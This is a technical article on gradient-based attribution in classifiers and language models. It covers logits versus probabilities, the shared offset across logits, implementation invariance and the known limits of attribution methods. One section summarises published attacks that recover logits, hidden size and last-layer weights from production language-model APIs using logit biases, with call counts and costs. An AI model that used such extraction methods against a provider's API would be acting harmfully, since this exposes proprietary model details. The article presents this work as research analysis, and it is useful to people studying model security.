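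Attributing the logit gave lower DiffID scores than attributing the probability in all nine combinations of classifier and dataset. The average drop was 0.1287, nearly a third of the probability's average score of about 0.40. In the same nine settings, the paper's new path improved on ordinary Integrated Gradients by only about 0.12 on average, so the choice of output mattered as much as the new path in this experiment.

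Kim and colleagues add that the ranking of the methods stayed the same, although they describe repeating only their own method with logits. With a DiffID of about 0.28, it would have scored below a rival that averages 0.39 with probabilities. The ranking can only have stayed the same if the other methods also scored lower with logits, which would mean that the effect is not specific to the new path.

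They explain the drop by saying that saturated logits have very small or unstable gradients. This reverses the usual argument, because the probability flattens out when a model is confident, while the logit can keep rising. That difference could still explain the result, because DiffID tracks the model's confidence. A probability attribution credits the pixels that raise the confidence along the path. A logit attribution also credits pixels that raise the logit after the probability is already close to one, where the test can no longer detect their effect. The test therefore favours the probability even if both maps correctly attribute their own outputs.

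The shared part g may also have contributed, but weight decay probably kept it small if these networks were trained like most image classifiers. Repeating the experiment with centred logits would settle this. If the DiffID stayed at about 0.28, g would not be responsible for the drop.

### Which outputs do language-model researchers use?

Researchers who study the internal workings of language models often avoid raw logits. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies what happens when an attention head, a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, is disabled. Later parts of the network often compensate, which is called self-repair. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

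Rushing and Nanda centre the logits at every position so that they do not mistake a rise in all the logits for a repair of the correct one. They note that they therefore cannot measure self-repair that shifts all the logits equally. This limitation matters little because such a shift does not change the predictions.

Centring can reverse the sign of the result. Part of the self-repair comes from LayerNorm, which divides the network's final activations by a measure of their size. Disabling a head often makes the activations smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and all the logits grow in magnitude. If they grow by 2%, a centred logit of 10 rises by 0.2, which offsets some of the damage, but a raw logit of −100 falls by 2, which makes the same repair look like further damage.

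Another common choice is the logit difference. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses it to test whether a method has found the important parts of a model. The benchmark pairs each prompt with a variant that has a different answer. It leaves the highest-ranked components alone and replaces the activations of the rest with those from the variant. It then measures the logit of the original answer minus that of the variant's answer, scaled so that replacing everything gives 0 and replacing nothing gives 1. Both logits come from the same run, so g cancels.

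However, the logit difference has no upper limit. Arora and colleagues point out that the score can rise far above 1 for some numbers of components and hide scores below 1 elsewhere in the average. They add a second measure, also independent of g, which counts how often the original answer's logit is higher than the variant's. Neither measure would show if a third answer became more likely than both. Arora and colleagues also use the logit difference as the output that the gradient methods in their comparison explain, including Integrated Gradients.

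Chen and colleagues use both of these outputs in their method, UNPACK, which traces credit backwards through a graph of the model's components. For an ordinary prediction, it starts from the target token's row of last-layer weights minus the average row, which corresponds to the centred logit. For prompts with two competing answers, it starts from the difference between the two answers' rows, which needs no centring.

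Nguyen reports that Inseq and Captum, two widely used packages for explaining generated text, typically attribute the log-probability of the next token. With that choice, g does not affect the attributions. The library that Chen and colleagues used for AttnLRP does not correct the output automatically, but its GPT-2 code includes a comment that warns about negative logits and advises explaining the softmax as well.

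Jantsch and colleagues used the raw logit of the chosen token, and Nguyen still did so in all the OLMoE experiments except the comparison of the three outputs. Nguyen also mentions Jacobian Scopes, a recent set of gradient methods that can explain a single logit, the whole distribution over next tokens or the model's confidence.

### Separating the causes

None of the three 2026 comparisons measured how large the shared part of the gradient is. Measuring it would take two backward passes per input, one for the gradient of the mean logit and one for the gradient of the centred logit. These two gradients add up to the logit gradient, so comparing their lengths shows how much of a logit map is shared by all the classes. Given the earlier analysis of training, the shared part should be small in image classifiers trained by gradient descent with weight decay, and may be larger in language models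 trained with Adam.

A few more comparisons would separate the effect of g from the other causes. For a method that is linear in the output it explains, such as Integrated Gradients, any difference between the attributions for the raw and the centred logit comes from g alone. Apart from numerical error, differences between the rankings for the log-odds, the log-probability and the probability come only from the path. The centred logit and the log-odds weight rival classes differently. Computing attributions for all five outputs on the same inputs, and repeating each run to measure the noise, would show which of these differences matters most in a given model.

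## What can predictions alone determine about a model?

Knowing only the chosen class at every input determines the decision boundaries but barely constrains the gradients. Knowing the exact probabilities around an input also determines the differences between logits there and the gradients of those differences, but not the shared function g that can be added to every logit. Explaining log-probabilities instead of logits therefore removes the ambiguity caused by g. But if two models' probabilities are only nearly equal, the gradients of their log-probabilities can still differ greatly unless both models are smooth.

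### Only the chosen class

Suppose an observer sees which class a model chooses for every input but no probabilities. For any positive function a(x) and any function g(x), the logits

$$\tilde f_i(x) = a(x)\, f_i(x) + g(x)$$

give the same choices as the original ones, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a number both preserve the order of the logits. Temperature is a familiar example. It divides all of a language model's logits by one constant before softmax, so it never changes which token is most likely.

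Unlike g, the function a changes the probabilities and their gradients. In the three-class example, let a(x) = exp(3(x₂ − 1)) and g = 0. Since a = 1 at (1, 1), the probabilities at that point stay the same, but the gradient of the cat's log-probability changes from (0.67, −0.24) to (0.67, 1.03). Raising x₂ now makes the cat more likely instead of less, although both classifiers choose the same class at every input.

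The choices do determine one thing about gradients. On the boundary between cat and dog, the two logits are equal, so their difference is zero and a only rescales its gradient:

$$\nabla\big[a\,(f_{\text{cat}} - f_{\text{dog}})\big] = a\,\nabla(f_{\text{cat}} - f_{\text{dog}})$$

On the boundary, the gradient of the logit difference is perpendicular to the boundary, and its direction is fixed unless the gradient is zero. In the example, the boundary is the line x₂ = 2x₁ and the gradient points in the direction of (2, −1). Away from the boundary, the logit difference is not zero, so a suitable a can give it any gradient.

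An observer who can also change a model's logits learns more. Some language-model APIs let users add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens before softmax. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes an earlier algorithm that needs only this option and the identity of the top token. The user raises the bias on another token until that token becomes the top one. The bias at that point equals the original difference between the two tokens' logits. Because the user knows the size of the bias, this also determines the scale that a left open. It does not determine g, which raises both logits equally.

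For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the search takes 800,000 calls per prompt, or eight per token. Their estimate uses a base-10 logarithm, but a search that halves the range each time requires base 2, which gives about 27 calls per token at the same precision.

### Exact probabilities

Now suppose that two classifiers, with logits $f_i$ and $\tilde f_i$, give the same probabilities throughout an open region, which is a region that contains a small ball around each of its points. Each logit is the log-probability plus the LogSumExp of its own classifier. Subtracting one classifier's logits from the other's cancels the log-probabilities:

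$$\tilde f_i(x) - f_i(x) = \widetilde{\mathrm{LSE}}(x) - \mathrm{LSE}(x)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the class, so the two sets of logits differ by a function g of the input that is the same for every class. Conversely, Srinivas and Fleuret proved that adding such a function to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two classifiers therefore have the same probabilities exactly when their logits differ by some shared g.

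Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and changes a weighted sum of logits, $\sum_i w_i f_i$, by g times the total of the weights. If the weights add up to zero, the sum equals $\sum_i w_i \log p_i$, so an observer can compute it from the probabilities. Otherwise, g can be chosen to give the sum any value and any gradient at a given input. The probabilities therefore determine C − 1 of the C dimensions of the logits at each input, including every logit difference and centred logit, but they do not determine any single logit, its gradient or the implicit density.

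An observer can also measure gradients that depend only on the probabilities. In the three-class example, the cat's log-probability is −0.345 at (1.1, 1) and −0.479 at (0.9, 1). Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives 0.67, the first entry of the log-probability gradient at (1, 1). The same measurement gives 0.67 for the altered classifier, even though its logit gradient is entirely different.

A classifier's probabilities in a ball of any size around x determine their gradient at x. Integrated Gradients also depends on the probabilities farther away, because it uses gradients along the whole path from the baseline to x. With a black baseline, two classifiers may agree on every photograph similar to x and still have different Integrated Gradients for their probabilities, because they disagree on the nearly black images near the start of the path.

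Exact probabilities on the data determine derivatives only in the directions in which the data vary. If a corner pixel is black in every digit image, the derivative with respect to that pixel can take any value without changing the predictions on those images.

### What a language-model API reveals

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues wrote that they knew of no production model whose API returned all the logits. Typical APIs returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

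A user who has the log-probability of every token can subtract the mean log-probability from each to get the centred logits, but cannot tell whether the model computed logits of 2, 1 and 0 or of 5, 4 and 3. Finlayson and colleagues describe this geometrically. The logits for a vocabulary of v tokens are a point in v-dimensional space, and adding the same number to all of them moves the point along a diagonal. Softmax gives every point on a diagonal the same probabilities, and subtracting the mean selects the one point on it whose coordinates sum to zero.

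Even an API that returns only five log-probabilities gives access to all of them if it accepts logit biases. One call without bias gives the log-probability of the most likely token. The next call adds a large bias β to four other tokens, so that these four and the original favourite fill the five places. The bias changes the sum in the denominator of softmax, but all five tokens share that sum, so it cancels in the differences:

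$$f_i - f_{\text{top}} = \log p'_i - \log p'_{\text{top}} - \beta$$

Here p′ is a token's probability after the bias is added. Each call covers four new tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 calls. No choice of biases reveals the offset, because the API applies softmax after adding the biases.

A model's predictions can reveal its hidden size and much of its last layer. The last layer computes the v logits from a hidden state of only d numbers, so the outputs vary in only about d independent directions. Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 next-token distributions from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and counted between 4,600 and 4,650 such directions. They guess that d is 4,096, a power of two, and that corrupted outputs account for the excess. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to an unknown d-by-d matrix, for less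 than $20.

These attacks still cannot recover g. If moving the hidden state in one direction raises every logit equally, softmax removes the change and the attacks count one direction too few. Finlayson and colleagues overlook this case in their proof that the probabilities fill d dimensions.

Predictions can even identify the model that made them. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a signature that comes from the normalisation layer near the end of most language models. This layer places the hidden states on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. For four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, each model's outputs were closer to its own ellipse than to any other by several orders of magnitude. The check needs only one next-token distribution. But the method begins by centring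 the log-probabilities, so two models that differ only by g have the same signature.

API users cannot measure input gradients, even for log-probabilities, because they can submit only whole tokens. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the vectors that represent tokens, and predictions for real text do not constrain what the model does between those vectors. Users can measure how much a log-probability changes when one token replaces another, and g does not affect that change.

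### Nearly equal probabilities

Two networks trained separately practically never give exactly the same probabilities, so the proof does not apply to them. Srinivas and Fleuret show in an appendix that nearly equal losses can have very different gradients. They add a small, rapid ripple to the loss:

$$\tilde\ell_i(x) = \ell_i(x) + \varepsilon \sin(mx)$$

The loss changes by at most ε, but if mx means m times the sum of the coordinates, the derivative with respect to each coordinate can change by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, that is 10 per coordinate. The absolute changes can add up to mεD over all D coordinates, which is 7,840 for a 784-pixel digit image.

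A ripple added directly to the loss can make it negative, which would require a probability above one. At (5, 1) in the three-class example, the cat's loss is only 0.0002, less than the height of the ripple. Adding the ripple to a single logit avoids this problem. Suppose we add

$$r(x) = 0.001 \sin\big(10{,}000\,(x_2 - x_1)\big)$$

to the cat's logit and leave the other two alone. No probability then changes by more than 0.00025 at any input, because a probability changes at most a quarter as fast as a single logit. The gradient of r at (1, 1) is (−10, 10).

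| At x = (1, 1) | Original | With the ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Gradient of the cat's log-probability | (0.67, −0.24) | (−2.68, 3.10) |
| Gradient of the cat-minus-dog logit difference | (2, −1) | (−8, 9) |
| Integrated Gradients of that difference, baseline (0, 0) | (2, −1) | (−8, 9) |

All the signs have reversed, even though these outputs do not depend on g. Integrated Gradients does not average the ripple away, because x₂ − x₁ is zero along the whole path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the ripple has the same gradient at every point on the path. SmoothGrad would remove this ripple, given enough samples, because its random noise crosses many crests.

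The crests are about 0.0006 apart. If x₁ and x₂ were pixels with 256 grey levels between 0 and 1, the ripple would go through six cycles between neighbouring levels. Slopes measured between these levels would be wrong by at most about 0.5, rather than 10.

Smoothness assumptions rule out such ripples. Let u be the difference between the same output of two models, for instance the cat's log-probability. If u is never larger than ε and its second derivative along a coordinate is never larger than K, then

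$$\left|\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_d}\right| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon K}$$

If u had a steeper slope while its second derivative stayed within K, u would soon exceed ε. With ε = 0.001 and K = 2, the derivatives can differ by at most 0.063, provided that the assumptions hold within about 0.03 on either side of the input. The bound does not apply to the ripple, whose second derivative reaches 100,000. ReLU networks have sharp bends, so the bound does not automatically apply to them either.

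Smoothness assumptions cannot rule out a shared function added to every logit. The function 5x₂ − 2x₁, which changed the cat's logit gradient from (2, 0) to (0, 5), is linear and so has no curvature. Smoothness can therefore limit the ambiguity in log-probabilities but not this ambiguity in raw logits.

Wang and colleagues' attack on BERT redirected the loss gradients but left almost all predictions unchanged, which is a practical case of the approximate ambiguity.

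Srinivas and Fleuret add that loss gradients are close to zero for confident predictions, so noise from training can easily dominate them even without a rapid ripple. This worry seems overstated for noise in the logits. When the cat's logit changes, the effect on the gradient of its log-probability is multiplied by 1 − p. The same factor makes the gradient small, so noise and signal shrink together. Rounding errors made after softmax do not shrink with the gradient.

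### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires an attribution method to always give identical attributions to functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. They argue that attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and this definition doesn't refer to how the network computes the output. A method that violates the axiom could give different explanations for two training runs that reached different weights for the same function.

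Gradients satisfy implementation invariance because they depend only on the function the network computes. Backpropagation passes through the internal layers, but the chain rule guarantees the same result whatever those layers are. DeepLIFT and LRP replace derivatives with ratios of finite changes, for which the chain rule generally fails. Sundararajan and colleagues give two equivalent networks that have different DeepLIFT and LRP attributions at the input (3, 1) but the same Integrated Gradients attributions.

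The axiom does not specify which function counts as the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) restates it as requiring that an attribution depend only on the mathematical mapping from the model's domain to its range. A softmax classifier contains two such mappings, one from inputs to logits and one from inputs to probabilities. The two three-class classifiers with cat gradients (2, 0) and (0, 5) compute the same probability function but different logit functions.

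| Attribution | Identical whenever the logits are equal? | Identical whenever the probabilities are equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient or Integrated Gradients of a raw logit | Yes | No |
| Gradient or Integrated Gradients of a log-probability or centred logit | Yes | Yes |
| LRP from any output | No | No |
| Grad-CAM from any output | No | No |

Grad-CAM fails in both columns because it depends on an internal layer, which can differ between models with equal outputs. Viering and colleagues modified models in ways that changed Grad-CAM's heat maps but, in theory, left every class score the same.

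If the probabilities define the model, Lerma and Lucas are right that Integrated Gradients is not model-agnostic when applied to softmax logits. Someone who treats the logits as the output, for instance because the network is also a trained density model, can apply the method to a logit without violating the axiom. Nguyen's requirement to state which score each attribution explains would make this choice explicit.

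The plain gradient of a softmax logit fails in the same way as Integrated Gradients. The argument does not apply to the logit of a sigmoid, because the probability determines that logit.

Lerma and Lucas also write that two equally good training runs are "less likely" to give conflicting maps with probabilities than with logits. The probability gradients cannot conflict if the two models' predicted probabilities are exactly equal near the input. But the probabilities from separate runs would probably be only nearly equal, and the ripple example shows that the gradients can then still conflict.

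### Shifted inputs and distant baselines

An attribution can still be unreliable in other ways after g is removed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, shifted the input instead of the logits. They trained a digit classifier on images with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a copy for images with values from −1 to 0. The copy has the same weights, but wᵀm is subtracted from the bias of each first-layer neuron, where w is the neuron's weights and m is the shift. This cancels the shift, so the copy gives the same output for each shifted image as the original gives for the unshifted one.

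Raw gradients were identical for the two networks, but gradient times input was not. In the three-class example, storing x₂ − 1 instead of x₂ changes the input from (1, 1) to (1, 0). The gradient of the cat-minus-dog difference is still (2, −1), but gradient times input changes from (2, −1) to (2, 0), even though the difference does not depend on g. The raw logit gradient passes the test of Kindermans and colleagues, but adding g to every logit changes it.

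Integrated Gradients failed with an all-zero baseline but passed with a black image as the baseline, because the shift moved black from 0 to −1 along with the data. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead, the pattern appeared in the attributions with both baselines. Shifting the baseline by the same pattern would have restored agreement, so the choice of baseline caused the failure. Implementation invariance does not cover this case because the two networks compute different functions of their own inputs.

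If two networks predict identical probabilities for every input, the input gradients of those probabilities are also identical, because identical functions have identical gradients. Kindermans and colleagues also write that gradients would differ between networks with different weights, even if the predictions were identical for every input. This can be true of the gradients of raw softmax logits, but not of probabilities.

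*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different problem. It proves that, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, complete and linear attribution methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model responds to changes near an input. These methods include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

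A user cannot tell from an Integrated Gradients score alone whether raising a variable would raise or lower the output. Suppose F is a function of one variable with F(0) = 0 and F(2) = 1. With a baseline of 0, completeness forces the score at x = 2 to be 1, whether F rises steadily to 1, reaches 1 early and stays flat, or climbs to a value of 2 and is falling back to 1 at x = 2.

In this example, functions that behave differently near the input share an attribution, whereas the softmax shift gives different attributions to models that behave identically. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a converse, that models can behave identically near the input but have different attributions because they differ around the baseline, far from the input. Neither of their results depends on softmax, so switching from logits to log-probabilities does not avoid these problems.

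Bilodeau and colleagues recommend studying a model's response to a particular change by defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs.
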